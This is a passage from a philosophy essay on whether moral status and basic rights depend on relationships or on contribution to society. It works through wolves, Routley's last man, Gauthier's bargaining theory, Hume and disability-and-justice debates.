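In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) gives the best-known defence of a human-centred ethics. He argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important or unimportant. For Williams, favouring humans need only express the idea that they matter more "to us". He thinks critics are mistaken to suppose that anyone who favours humans must think they matter most in the scheme of things.

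Peter Singer and others call this preference speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams thinks the two have different structures. When racists had to justify themselves, they could not just say "he's black", so they invented claims about intellect and character. But "It's a human being" already works as a reason, Williams argues. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking about their mental powers. He adds that a white man is already prejudiced if he thinks the only question about people of colour is how "we" should treat "them". With animals, Williams says, how we should treat them is the only question there could be, because they can't argue back and humans will always have to act as their trustees.

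Williams regards concern for animals' suffering as part of a humane outlook, and thinks opponents of speciesism are often right about particular policies. But he rejects the idea that this concern needs a justification from outside human life. To show where that idea might lead, he imagines wise and benevolent aliens who decide that this part of the universe would be better without us. Someone who has renounced every human loyalty might have to agree with them. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is then the only question left.

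Singer and Julian Savulescu have criticised the essay. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends it against them, and lists among Savulescu's complaints that Williams plays down speciesism's similarity to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Even if Williams can answer these complaints, loyalty to one's species doesn't settle what humans owe to a wolf. It gives humans a reason to do more for one another. People who are loyal to their families save their own children first, but they don't infer that other children may be tortured.

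Zanghellini offers a similar defence, arguing that ethics has to give human interests a special place, at least when vital interests conflict. If starving rats were about to eat a village's last food, the villagers would not stop to weigh the rats' interests equally with their own. Zanghellini argues that this doesn't depend on humans being superior, because we would also fight vampires who surpassed us in reason and sensitivity but could live only by feeding on us. Zanghellini still holds that animals have moral rights, because their well-being matters independently of ours.

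The vampire example shows that people would put their own lives first, which most of us would find excusable. But people in a famine may also put their own children before a neighbour's, and nobody concludes that the neighbour's children have a lower moral status. A hiker who torments a wolf that poses no danger to him has no such excuse. So the special place Zanghellini gives to human interests is compatible with full basic rights for wolves.

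To use these arguments, relationalists would need to show that because humans cannot step outside their own viewpoint, the moral status of other beings must depend on humans. Neither Williams nor Zanghellini shows this, and Zanghellini rejects it. Astronomers can measure the Moon's mass only with human instruments and mathematics, but the Moon would have the same mass without them. *Value, Metaphysics and Anthropocentrism* similarly treats the human standpoint as a limiting condition from which we start, not as what brings values into existence.

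A relationalist may answer that value, unlike mass, depends on a human perspective, and Sætra mentions philosophers who think that the very notion of value does. Even if the notion does, what is bad for an animal need not depend on people. "Poison" is a human notion too, but arsenic would still poison wolves on a planet without people. Zanghellini mentions the "five freedoms", a worldwide standard for the treatment of livestock modelled on the four freedoms that Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed for human beings in 1941. A hungry hen would be badly off even if Roosevelt had never given his speech.

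The same point answers relationalists who reply that the properties view is just as human-centred. Zanghellini suspects that we prize sentience and similar capacities partly because we have them ourselves. Even if that is how people came to notice that sentience matters, it does not follow that a fish's pain matters only because it resembles ours.

### Relations without humans

A relationalist can instead reject the second premise and let other relations count. Puzio proposes an "eco-relational" approach, named after the Greek word for a house, because a house has many occupants, whereas the word "environment" suggests humans in the middle with everything else around them. Puzio argues that human life depends on bacteria, insects and plants, and that even supposedly human abilities are joint achievements. For instance, a surgeon who operates with a robot works differently because of it, and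 the two perform the operation together.

Puzio also draws on sub-Saharan African philosophers who describe a "web of life" in which all things are connected. On this view, even a river is morally considerable, because other lives depend on it. The wolf doesn't need a relationship with humans to be morally considerable, because it belongs to a pack that affects the deer, which in turn affect the forest.

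This avoids the charge that human responses confer all moral status. But if everything is connected, connection can't distinguish a wolf from the virus that infects it or the rock it sleeps under. Someone who accepts the web of life might accept that all of them matter morally in some way. But that doesn't settle which of them has a right not to be tortured, and the obvious reason to choose the wolf over the rock is that a rock cannot suffer.

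A river can matter because lives depend on it without mattering for its own sake, just as a hospital deserves protection because of its patients. Appealing to the web of life replaces usefulness to humans with usefulness to living things, which is less parochial but does not establish that the river itself has moral status.

Puzio says that ethics cannot rest on relationships alone, because how we treat a being can't depend only on our subjective relationship with it, and cites human dignity as a concept meant to protect people however others see them. A wolf driven out of its pack would benefit from similar protection, because it can still feel pain as much as before, even though it has lost most of its relations with other wolves.

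### Requiring mutuality

Relationalists might also exclude the volleyball and the blanket by counting only mutual relations. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh already call for mutual recognition. A dog would qualify because it greets its owner, learns the household's habits and protests when they change. Boomer would not qualify if it never had any experiences, however much the soldiers loved it.

Requiring relations to be mutual makes the theory less anthropocentric, since the other party's experience now counts as well as the human's. But a being needs certain mental properties to take part in a mutual relation, which is a difficulty familiar from earlier disputes. The requirement also makes the position of wild animals worse. A one-sided relationalist could say that people who admire wolves from afar have given them some standing. If the relation must be mutual, that admiration gives no standing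 to a wolf that has never seen a human.

A relationalist could combine this reply with Puzio's and count mutual relations among nonhumans. Wolves hunt and raise their pups together, so most would qualify without any human involvement. Solitary animals would have a weaker claim. Adult polar bears spend most of their lives alone, and it would be strange if torturing them were less wrong than torturing wolves.

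### The last man and the wild wolf

In 1973, the philosopher Richard Routley devised a case in which human society no longer exists. The last person to survive the collapse of the world system goes about "eliminating, as far as he can, every living thing, animal or plant" (quoted in Lamb 2018, *The Last Man*). The killing can be assumed to be painless. Routley was attacking a principle he called "basic chauvinism", that people may do as they wish provided that they don't harm others or risk harming themselves irreparably. If "others" means other humans, that principle implies that the last man does nothing wrong, but Routley thought he plainly does.

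Philosophers often take the example to prove that nature has intrinsic value, meaning value apart from its usefulness. Lamb argues that, if we share Routley's reaction, his first version of the example shows only that the principle is false and that ethics needs some "environmental grounds" for judging actions. It does not establish what those grounds are. Routley denied that trees must have rights for it to be wrong to destroy them. Lamb quotes the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who thought that even the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, though not a duty to the painting.

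Reactions to such cases also vary. In 1903 G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one filthy, and judged it better that the beautiful one exist. By 1912 he had come to think that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling or consciousness. Someone who shares Moore's later view may not be much troubled by the last man's destruction of the trees.

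The last man case is therefore a better test of theories of moral status if his victim can suffer. Suppose he traps wild wolves and kills them slowly because he enjoys it, and no other human will ever know. If he wrongs the wolves, which theory explains why?

If a being's moral status comes from each person's own experience of it, relationalism cannot explain why the only person left wrongs the wolves. He experiences them as toys, so on this view he does them no wrong. If he became fond of one, he would wrong only that wolf.

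Coeckelbergh's suggestion that moral status is a social fact is open to nearly the same objection. Banknotes stop being money when the state that issued them collapses, and if the moral status of wolves was the same kind of fact, it disappeared with the society that maintained it. The hiker's case is easier for this version, since an existing society may have laws and customs that protect wolves. But this version still implies that in a country without such protections, the hiker does not wrong the wolf.

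Neither case refutes the approach that starts from Levinas. The trapped wolf confronts the last man and makes a claim on him that holds despite his indifference. But the difficulty about the stranger and the stone returns, because the steel trap makes no claim on him, and only a fact about the wolf explains the difference.

An appeal to capacities also gets the right answer, because people could have cared for these wolves, even if the people are gone. Routley considered a similar repair to the principle he was attacking, which would also make an act wrong if it would harm others if they were placed in the environment. He thought it "none too adequate". Applied to wolves, this kind of repair gives an odd reason for the right verdict. Tormenting a wolf seems wrong because of what it does to the wolf, not because somebody might once have been fond of it.

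Wolves would still have relations with one another after humanity ended. Puzio's approach therefore gives us a reason to condemn the last man alive for destroying a pack, though less reason to object if he killed a wolf cast out of its pack.

One further version can explain why every wolf is protected. On Sætra's account, Clare Palmer holds that our responsibilities to a being depend on both its capacities and our interactions with it. Someone who accepts this can agree with Kymlicka and Donaldson that sentience already protects the wolf and that shared life gives the dog something more. This position is not objectionably anthropocentric, but it stops short of social relationalism about basic moral status.

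The contribution view is more vulnerable to this objection than relationalism in general because it ties rights to human society specifically. A relationalist can count more kinds of relations, but contributions to human society always go to humans. As an account of basic rights, the view fails both tests, because the wild wolf has contributed nothing to human society, and in the last man case there is no human society left to contribute to.

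The reference to humans is harmless for earned rights, since these rights are a return for work done for humans. Florida's fund for retired police dogs, for example, does not wrong wild wolves by excluding them. Critics may still object that the fund rewards usefulness, but that objection differs from the one about the wolf in the snare, whose right not to be tortured is not earned.

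## What counts as a contribution, and why it might earn rights

Florida measures a police dog's contribution by its years of service. A dog that worked for five years without finding anything qualifies for the state's fund, while a pet that once woke a street to a fire does not, although it may have saved more lives. If the legislature had counted lives or money instead, different dogs would have qualified. Anyone who thinks that contribution earns rights has to explain what counts as a contribution and why it should earn rights.

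### Five senses of "contribution"

Suppose a baker has an apprentice and a cat. In her first month the apprentice makes bread that sells for £300, but the flour she spoils and the baker's time she takes up cost £500. The cat saves £100 a month by keeping mice out of the storeroom, and eats £20 worth of food.

The cat and the apprentice both contribute in the sense of causing a benefit, since each gives the baker something he would otherwise lack. Net contribution is the benefit minus the cost of including whoever provides it. The cat's net contribution is £80 and the apprentice's is minus £200.

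The apprentice contributes more clearly than the cat in the other three senses. She intends to contribute, because she is trying to help, while the cat is only hunting mice. She has a role with duties. The cat may have a role too, if the baker keeps it as a mouser and not just as a pet. She also keeps the rules, by turning up on time and not stealing from the till. A neighbour who never buys bread also contributes in this last sense, because the bakery could not survive if people stole from it.

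Most people would say that the baker owes the apprentice her month's wages, even though he lost money on her. This suggests that rights don't depend on net contribution, because if they did, the cat would have a better claim on him than she does.

People also change their minds about which activities count. The political theorist Stuart White, writing in Boston Review, recalls that in 1911 the British liberal Leonard Hobhouse thought a mother who stayed at home with young children was serving the community and should be paid for it. By the early 1990s, many Americans treated single mothers who did this as the prime example of people who take without giving. White asks how to draw the line without being arbitrary, and whether a contribution has to be work, since some people provide capital instead.

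### Mutual advantage

Four arguments connect contribution with rights, and they rely on different senses of the word. The harshest treats justice as a bargain that binds only parties who each gain from it:

1. People have reason to accept limits on what they may do only if they gain from a scheme in which everyone accepts such limits.
2. They gain from accepting limits on how they treat another being only if it can benefit them by cooperating or hurt them by refusing.
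3. A being has rights only if others have reason to accept limits on how they treat it.
4. So a being that can neither benefit nor hurt others in this way has no rights.

Thomas Hobbes thought that every human passes this test, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, replies that people's abilities are plainly unequal, and that some people, such as children and the badly injured, depend on others for their basic needs.

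The best-known modern version is the philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which Farrelly (2004) excerpts in *Contemporary Political Theory*. Gauthier tries to derive morality from non-moral premises about rational choice. He argues that rational people would agree to restrain themselves because each is better off when everyone shows restraint. They would also have reason to keep the agreement when cheating looks profitable, because people with a settled disposition to keep such agreements get chances to cooperate that known cheats do not.

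### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume's *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), starts with situations in which rules of property would be useless. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need them, and after a shipwreck nobody blames the survivors for seizing whatever will keep them alive. Hume infers that justice owes its existence entirely to its usefulness to the public.

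Hume then imagines a rational species living among us, so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He concludes that the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They could have no rights or property. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them, and only our compassion would protect them.

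Hume says that humans are plainly in this position towards animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over the people he calls "barbarous Indians" tempted them to "imagine" themselves in the same position, and to throw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". In many nations, he says, men hold women in a similar slavery, but women are commonly able to break up the men's alliance and gain a share of their rights. The word "imagine" suggests that Hume thought the Europeans were mistaken. But on his theory, they could be wrong about justice only if they were wrong about how much more powerful they were. If the gap in power had been as wide as they supposed, their conduct would have been cruel but not unjust.

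The creatures' usefulness would not earn them rights either. Even if they ploughed every field and built every house, their masters could take this labour without offering anything for it. Gauthier draws the same conclusion about horses. Humans benefit from horses, he says, but do not cooperate with them, and a party that gains most by coercing a weaker one has no reason to stop. Under mutual advantage, then, a party earns rights through its power to withhold a contribution or do damage, rather than through the contribution itself.

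Hume's reasoning also has a gap. He says the restraints of justice would be useless in our dealings with the creatures because "no inconvenience ever results" from our power over them. That power causes us no inconvenience, but the creatures can lose everything they have. The rules would be useless to the public only if the public excludes the creatures, and Hume needs a reason for excluding them. He says society requires "a degree of equality", but this assumes that weakness excludes them, which is the point in dispute.

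### A worked example

Suppose that A and B can each grow 10 units of food alone, or 30 in total together. Cooperation gives them an extra 10 to divide. Gauthier's method compares what each person gives up with what he stood to gain. A won't accept less than 10, and can't hope for more than 20, since B would then do better alone. The same is true of B, so each has 10 units at stake. The rational bargain makes the largest proportional concession as small as possible. Here each gives up half of the 10 units at stake and takes 15.

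Now C asks to join. C would add 1 unit, but needs 4 to live and cannot work without them. If C joins, the total rises to 31, and after C has eaten, 27 are left for A and B. Each of them gets 13.5 instead of 15, so neither has a reason to admit C, and on the mutual advantage view C therefore has no claim to anything.

A and B would still have more than the 10 units each could grow alone, so all three could gain from cooperating. C loses out because A and B do even better without C, and C cannot make that option worse for them. If C could add 5 units, A and B would keep 31 between them instead of 30, so they would want C as a partner. If C could add only 1 unit but was able to burn 5 units of their crop, giving C the 4 units would leave them with 27 instead of 25. In both cases C would acquire a claim, even though C would be no hungrier or more deserving than before.

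Gauthier accepts this sort of result. He writes that people who lower the average level of well-being are "not party to the moral relationships" his theory supports. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) treats disability as a limit case for such theories.

Gauthier wants to derive all of morality from mutual advantage, so in principle it could support any kind of right. But such a right lasts only as long as its holder has bargaining power. Gauthier forbids people to improve their position by worsening someone else's, but says that this rule has no force among beings who cannot hope to cooperate for mutual benefit. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, in a 1990 article that Farrelly also excerpts, infers from this that we would violate no rights if we used non-contributors in experiments on pain. It is hard to believe that C's right not to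 be tortured depends on the size of a harvest.

Mutual advantage is more plausible as an account of the earned rights that equals create when they trade, but the political philosopher John Rawls rejects it even for these rights. In an example of Stark's, Marty and Mary will receive $100 if they agree how to divide it. Marty is desperate and Mary hardly cares, so she holds out for $75 and gets it. Both are better off than without a deal. Rawls would deny that this makes the division just, because the split only reflects Mary's stronger bargaining position.

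### Reciprocity

According to Becker, in *Reciprocity*, people reciprocate when they repay a benefit with a proportionate benefit, or answer a harm with a proportionate harm. An argument for rights based on returning good goes like this:

1. Those who benefit from others' efforts in a shared scheme owe them a fair return.
2. This being's efforts have benefited the members of such a scheme.
3. So the members owe it a fair return.

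The first premise is a moral principle and does not appeal to self-interest, so contributors are still owed something after they lose their bargaining power. A retired miner can no longer threaten to strike, but the people who burned the coal still owe him his pension.

The premise needs limits. Becker notes that it is disputed how to measure a fitting return and whether we owe one for benefits we never invited. If a man washes a stranger's car unasked, the stranger benefits, but few people would say the man has a right to payment. The argument is strongest when the contributor fills a role that others have set up and want filled.

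The argument from contribution supports earned rights, but it does not show that those who contribute nothing have no rights, because people may also owe things that are not returns for contributions. Excluding non-contributors requires a further claim, which Buchanan calls the "reciprocity thesis": only those who contribute, or at least could, have any right to a society's resources.

Applied strictly to the three farmers, the thesis gives C little more than mutual advantage does. If C somehow managed a season's work, A and B would owe C a return on 1 unit, which is well short of the 4 that C needs.

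### Buchanan's alternative

Buchanan calls both mutual advantage and the fairness-based version of the thesis "justice as reciprocity". He groups them because both make rights depend on what he calls strategic capacities, the powers to help or harm that someone can use to influence self-interested people. He contrasts them with subject-centred justice, on which basic rights to resources rest on an individual's needs or non-strategic capacities. On this view, C's claim to food could rest on hunger, and it would be just as strong if C added nothing to the harvest.

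This resembles the properties view of moral status, which also leaves room for earned rights. Buchanan finds it plausible that in some voluntary enterprises only those who help to create a product have a just claim to a share of it. But he rejects the much stronger claim that contributing is the only way to have a right to resources.

He also argues that whether someone can contribute depends on how others have organised the work. Suppose A and B can choose between two methods of farming. The complicated one yields 30 units, but C would be a burden under it. The simpler one yields 28, and C could add 5 and eat only 4, which would leave A and B with 29. Whether A and B are entitled to choose the complicated method for one extra unit looks like a question of justice, but the reciprocity thesis cannot answer it, because who the contributors are depends on which method A and B choose.

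In *The Limits of Reciprocity*, a chapter that discusses Buchanan's criticism, Schmidtz (2012) holds that reciprocity is at the core of a just society but that any principle is at most one element of justice. This is a reasonable defence of reciprocity, but accepting it means giving up the reciprocity thesis, because if justice has other elements, one of them might give C a claim that C's harvest does not.

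### Unable and unwilling

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested a position between self-interest and strict impartiality, in which people are committed on principle to treating well those who treat them well. Brian Barry objected that this still excludes anyone who has no benefits to give. Lister (2010) replies in *Justice and Reciprocity* that whether it excludes them depends on what we count as reciprocating.

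For Lister, the point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals. Someone who could contribute but refuses is not treating the others as equals, but someone who can't contribute shows them no disrespect. Our duty to share fairly therefore depends on reasonable assurance that those who can reciprocate will, but it doesn't require everyone to make a net contribution. Lister (2011) draws the same distinction in *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity*.

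This changes the verdict on C. If 1 unit is all that C can add, C has done C's part, and A and B owe C a fair share of the 31 units, even though they would keep more food if they left C out. Even an equal division would give each of the three about 10.3 units, slightly more than A or B could grow alone. A fourth person, D, who could add 10 units but prefers to do nothing and eat from the common store, has no such claim, although D may be no greater a drain on the store than C.

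So reciprocity need not mean mutual advantage. Contributing, in the relevant sense, means keeping the rules, and Rawls similarly speaks of those who "do their part as the rules and procedure require". Stark distinguishes a strict kind of mutual advantage, in which all contributors gain and nobody else does, from a relaxed kind, in which all contributors gain and others may too. If a scheme gave A and B 13.5 units each, more than they would get working alone, and gave C the other 4, it would be mutually advantageous in the relaxed sense even if C counted as a non-contributor.

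Reciprocity also works differently in Lister's argument than in Becker's definition. For Becker, receiving a benefit calls for a return. According to New Books Network's *Andrew Lister, "Justice and Reciprocity" (Oxford UP, 2024)*, Lister's recent book treats reciprocity as a limiting condition on other duties. C's share is then based on C's standing as an equal, and willingness to reciprocate only keeps C from forfeiting it. This claim is much weaker than the claim that contribution grounds rights.

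Lister does not apply even this condition to every duty. We have duties not to murder or torture people who would do both to us, and to save them from starving or drowning if we can do so with little sacrifice. These duties concern what happens to a person, whereas duties of fair sharing concern how one person's share compares with another's. D can't demand an equal share of the harvest, but A and B may not torture D for being lazy or let D starve when they have plenty.

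Still, Lister says that we cannot owe duties of justice to beings who are wholly incapable of mutual recognition, unless they will develop the capacity or once had it. We do have duties of humanity towards beings who never have this capacity, such as the duty not to cause them pointless suffering. Hume similarly held that we owe some creatures humanity but not justice, though his reason was that they are powerless. Lister's version of reciprocity can therefore support earned rights and a membership right to a fair share of what a society produces, but the right not to be tortured needs some other basis.

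### Desert

A firefighter who carries a child out of a burning house deserves a medal, and even people who got nothing from the rescue can see that. A debt of reciprocity falls on those who benefited, but desert does not depend on who benefited:

1. Anyone who does something valuable for others deserves a reward in proportion to its value.
2. This being has done something valuable for others.
3. So it deserves a proportionate reward.

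Deserving a reward does not by itself give the being a right to it. A sprinter who is well ahead when she pulls a muscle may have deserved to win, but the gold medal belongs to whoever crossed the line first. For desert to become a claim-right, somebody must owe the reward, usually because of a rule or a promise. Once there is such a rule, the right seems to depend mostly on the rule rather than on desert.

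It's also hard to say how much anyone deserves. If A left the partnership, output would fall from 30 units to 10, so A seems responsible for 20. By the same reasoning, B is responsible for 20 too, but the two shares add up to 40 units and the harvest is only 30. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Brief History of Justice* describes this as a general difficulty for the principle that shares should be proportional to contributions. The division of labour makes contributions hard to separate, because what each person can contribute depends on what the others do.

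Hume thought that a rule giving the most property to the most virtuous people would destroy society, because merit is hard to see and everybody overrates their own. He did think that people should keep what their industry produces, but his reason was that this encourages industry. That reason concerns future work, so it would justify rewarding someone whose work is over only if the reward encouraged others.

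Rewarding effort instead of results would suit C better, since C may work as hard as A and produce only a small fraction as much. Rawls's view that nobody deserves their natural talents also supports rewarding effort, because C's small harvest may be due only to bad luck. But effort is even harder to measure than results, and customers seldom want to pay more for a loaf because the baker struggled to make it.

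Whichever measure we choose, desert can support only earned rights, because rewards are proportional to what someone has done and the right not to be tortured is not. A person who has done twice as much good as her neighbour may deserve twice the bonus, but she has no stronger claim than he has not to be tortured.

### Exploitation

Hume's creatures give the mutual advantage theorist no reason for restraint because they are too weak to resist. Many readers will react in the opposite way, and think that taking everything from them is worse because they can't resist. The argument from exploitation spells out this reaction:

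1. It is wrong to use another's weakness to take the benefit of its work on unfair terms.
2. A society takes the benefit of this being's work, and the being is too weak to refuse or to bargain.
3. The society gives it less than fair terms would require.
4. So the society wrongs the being, which has a claim either to fair terms or to be left alone.

Gauthier accepts part of this for people who can bargain. If you seize the products of my labour and then offer me a deal, he says, I may have to accept it, but I won't comply willingly. He therefore rules out such seizures among potential partners, but not seizures by the powerful from the powerless, which are the easiest to carry out.

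The third premise depends on an account of fair terms. Lister holds that it is unjust to exploit one's good luck to claim a larger share of what people produce together, unless the inequality benefits the others. He discusses Seana Shiffrin's example of a racist employer who would pay more to a job applicant of the race he favours. The applicant needn't devote her life to fighting racism, but she may not use the employer's prejudice to bargain for a higher salary than her colleagues get.

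Unfair terms can also turn reciprocity into exploitation. White points out that if people had a duty to contribute no matter how unequal their society was, the worst off might have a duty to "cooperate in their own exploitation". He concludes that a community must secure certain opportunities for its members before it can demand work from them.

The argument supports an earned right to a fair return on work already done, and a right not to be forced into service, which a being can have before it has done any work. But it would do little for C. If C gathers 1 unit of food alone and A and B take it, they have exploited C and should give it back. If they don't take it, they have not exploited anyone, but C is still 3 units short.

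Exploitation also requires a victim. A carpenter who wears out a hammer and throws it away has got years of work from it and given nothing in return, but he hasn't exploited the hammer, because he can't wrong it. The first premise applies only to beings that others can already wrong, so a being's work may explain what people owe it, but not why they can owe it anything.

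## Is contribution necessary? People who cannot contribute

Two women live in the same care home. One drove a bus until she had a brain injury at fifty, and the other has had a profound cognitive disability since birth. They now have the same abilities and need the same care. The driver may have earned a pension that the other woman hasn't, but a nurse who hurt them for fun would wrong both women equally.

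The case supports a short argument against the claim that contribution is necessary for basic rights:

1. Some people with profound cognitive disabilities never make a net contribution to human society.
2. These people have full basic rights.
3. So a being can have full basic rights without making a net contribution.

Anyone who thinks that basic rights require a net contribution has to reject one of the premises. Gauthier in effect rejects the second. In a footnote that Stark quotes, he says that talk of enabling disabled people to live productive lives is a euphemism when the services they need exceed anything they could produce. He says old people are different because they have earned their benefits through earlier work. By this reasoning, the bus driver has earned at least some of her care and the other woman has earned none of hers.

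Few philosophers follow Gauthier here. Rawls took it "as obvious" that we have a duty towards all human beings, however severe their disabilities. Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, notes that Rawls doesn't say whether it is a duty of justice. Most defenders of contribution therefore keep the second premise. Some reply that net contribution is the wrong measure, and that nearly everyone contributes in a wider sense. Others say that the first premise is true of many people only because of how we have organised work. A third group accepts the conclusion but holds that contribution is still necessary for certain other claims.

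In *Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution*, DeVidi, Klausen and Lowry (2023) sort the replies to this problem into three strategies: drop the requirement to contribute, widen what counts as a contribution, or make only some claims of justice depend on cooperation. They ask how people with significant cognitive disabilities can be full and equal citizens. This is mainly a question about membership, so a successful answer may have no bearing on the right not to be tortured.

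### Dropping the requirement

Rawls thought of society as a system of cooperation in which everyone who does their part benefits. To keep the theory simple, he assumed that all citizens can cooperate fully over a complete life, and he set aside people whose disabilities are too severe for this. He hoped to extend the theory to them later, and left open whether he would have to reject the theory if he could not.

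Martha Nussbaum thinks a theory of justice should not centre on reciprocity. In her view, every being with human dignity is entitled to a decent life, which she spells out in a list of ten central capabilities. Nobody has to contribute to qualify, so the two women in the care home have the same claim.

One practical worry about this is that people may stop supporting a scheme that gives a great deal to those who can never give anything back. Insurance solves part of the problem, since those who pay for the sick today can expect help when they fall ill themselves. But Brian Barry admitted that this reasoning does not cover "chronic bad risks", who have no prospect of ever repaying. Cai, in *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice*, replies that we should not confuse what justice demands with what people are willing to support. Norms of reciprocity can change,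 and Cai argues that institutions for sharing risks could foster more generous ones. Even if they could not, taxpayers' refusal to fund the second woman's care would show only that her rights were insecure, not that she had none.

DeVidi and colleagues have a different objection. They argue that if society expects nothing of a disabled person, it has an excuse for not creating ways for her to contribute, and people will go on assuming that she has nothing to offer. Nussbaum could answer that her list already includes the opportunity to work. They reply that she reaches the right conclusion in the wrong way, because she treats this opportunity as one more benefit for disabled people to receive, when they want to be seen as people who can benefit others.

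### The Ontario interviews

The evidence that people want this comes from a study by Klausen, who interviewed eleven "independent facilitators" in Ontario between June and September 2016. These professionals help adults with significant cognitive disabilities work out what they want and make their own decisions. One of their stated aims is to help people "claim" full citizenship. Klausen asked them what that involves and asked for stories about people they had supported.

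The facilitators described a full citizen as someone whom others see as having something worthwhile to contribute, and who can contribute it within relationships that everyone involved values. When Klausen asked about contribution, they brought up relationships unprompted, and when asked about relationships, they brought up contribution. Nearly all refused to describe their work as making people more independent, because this wrongly implied that people without disabilities are independent. None thought full citizenship required taking part in the economy. One suggested that a person's uniqueness is enough of a contribution, but the others generally spoke of gifts, skills and talents that a person can choose to offer.

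All this evidence is second-hand. Klausen relied on facilitators rather than on the disabled people themselves because many of those people would find it hard to put an abstract political demand into words, they communicate in many different ways, and some have learned to distrust researchers. Relatives are not an ideal source either, since they can confuse what a person wants with what is good for that person. Facilitators try to keep the two apart, but the study had to assume that they succeed. Their clients are also few and have chosen the service, so they may not be typical. The facilitators were already committed to full citizenship as a goal, so it is not very surprising that they described their clients' wishes in those terms. DeVidi and colleagues disclose that DeVidi chairs the board of a charity that provides facilitation in Ontario, and that a facilitation organisation partly funded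 the study.

If the facilitators are right about what their clients want, that is a good reason to give people more chances to contribute, but it does not make contribution a condition of having rights. Most of us badly want friends too, yet a friendless person has the same rights as anyone else.

The duty to help people contribute also has to apply before they have contributed anything. DeVidi and colleagues compare it to the duty to provide schools and vaccines, which allow children to develop into citizens. So on their account, disabled people have at least one important claim on society, the claim to support, that they do not acquire by contributing.

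### Widening what counts

The second strategy keeps the requirement but makes it easier to meet. Eva Kittay writes that her daughter Sesha, who has a profound cognitive disability, will never be materially productive, but that her sweetness and love enrich the lives of the people she meets. DeVidi and colleagues find four ideas of contribution in Kittay's work. A person might contribute by needing care, which gives others the chance to provide it, or simply by being in the world. A person might also contribute by showing affection that happens to sustain a relationship, or by acting in order to sustain one.

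They think only the last of these is close to right. Their own test is that a contribution must be something a person chooses to do because they know somebody else values it. A man who cannot speak, but who saves the crossword for his housemate because he has seen that she enjoys it, passes this test. If he leaves the newspaper on a chair and she happens to find it, she benefits but he has not contributed.

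Christie Hartley requires only a "capacity for engagement", which means being able to recognise others as living, responsive beings and to show them that recognition. A care-home resident who smiles when a nurse comes in has this capacity. Hartley argues that such people can form relationships of trust and companionship, and that these relationships are direct contributions to a society founded on mutual respect.

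Hartley's account still leaves some people out. In 2020 she placed those who are wholly unable to communicate outside the scope of justice. They include some infants with anencephaly, who are born without much of the brain, and people who merely respond to stimuli such as light or sound. She describes the group as "extraordinarily small".

Sean Aas argues in *You Didn't Build That* (2019) that ordinary obedience to rules is a contribution, because basic social institutions make it much easier to produce things together and everyone who complies with them helps to maintain them. The baker's neighbour, who never buys bread but doesn't steal it either, would count as a contributor. DeVidi and colleagues reply that following the rules is mostly a matter of not disrupting what others do. We criticise people who break the rules but seldom thank anyone for keeping them, and it is hard to imagine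 someone who had done nothing else feeling that they had given something to society.

This may be true, but it counts against Aas only if contributors have to recognise what they are giving. DeVidi and colleagues require this, so their test is harder to pass than Hartley's or Aas's. Some people with profound disabilities probably do not know what others value, or cannot act on that knowledge. DeVidi and colleagues answer that we should always presume a person can contribute with the right support, and be very reluctant to conclude otherwise, since people have so often underestimated those with disabilities.

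This is a sensible rule for a social worker, because wrongly judging that someone cannot contribute does serious harm. But presuming that everyone can contribute does not make it true. If the second woman's right not to be tortured depended on the presumption, conclusive proof that she could not contribute would remove the right. DeVidi and colleagues avoid this result by adding that society has an unconditional duty to meet everyone's basic needs, which amounts to dropping the contribution requirement where it would do the most harm.

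### Too narrow or too wide

If contribution is a condition of basic rights, defining it narrowly, such as by paid work or acts that a person chooses because others value them, leaves some people without rights. Defining it broadly enough to include everybody avoids this problem, but then contribution no longer explains why anybody has rights.

Kittay's first two ideas count too many things as contributions. If needing care is a contribution because it gives others the chance to provide it, then a house fire contributes by giving firefighters the chance to be brave. If merely being in the world is enough, then the second woman contributes, but so does every object, including her bed.

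Sesha's affection is a much better candidate, since most people would agree that she gives something real to those around her. But another girl with the same disability might be withdrawn and often angry, and her carers might get no pleasure from her company. Her claim not to be hurt would be no weaker than Sesha's. Kittay would presumably agree, because elsewhere she seems to base citizenship on the need for care itself and to drop the requirement of reciprocity.

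*Disability and Contractual Expectations* raises a further problem with appealing to what others gain. Beaudry considers how one might persuade purely self-interested people to include those with severe intellectual disabilities. One could argue that they create jobs for carers, that their needs lead to better health services, and that they teach the rest of us about our own vulnerability. Beaudry objects that their status would then last only as long as these benefits did. If another industry, such as making yoga mats, could create as many jobs, the argument from jobs would no longer support including them. Beaudry agrees that looking after a person is more meaningful than making yoga mats, but points out that appealing to this difference relies on a moral concern that self-interest doesn't supply.

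Hartley's position is more complicated, because the capacity for engagement does seem relevant to how we should treat someone. But it may matter because it indicates what kind of mind the person has, not because of anything the person gives to society. To separate the two, imagine a sailor alone on an island who will never meet anyone again. She still has the capacity, but she contributes nothing to mutual respect or to anything else in human society. If a pilot would wrong her by bombing her for sport, her contribution is not what makes it wrong. Hartley could reply that the capacity is enough, whether or not anybody benefits from it, but that would bring her close to the properties view.

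Some of the people whom Hartley excludes may feel nothing, in which case torture could not hurt them. But if someone who cannot communicate does feel pain, their inability to tell us about it is no reason to think we may inflict it. Hartley's claim is about the scope of justice, so she can allow that other moral duties protect this person. The right not to be tortured would then rest on something other than engagement.

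### Trust instead of bargaining

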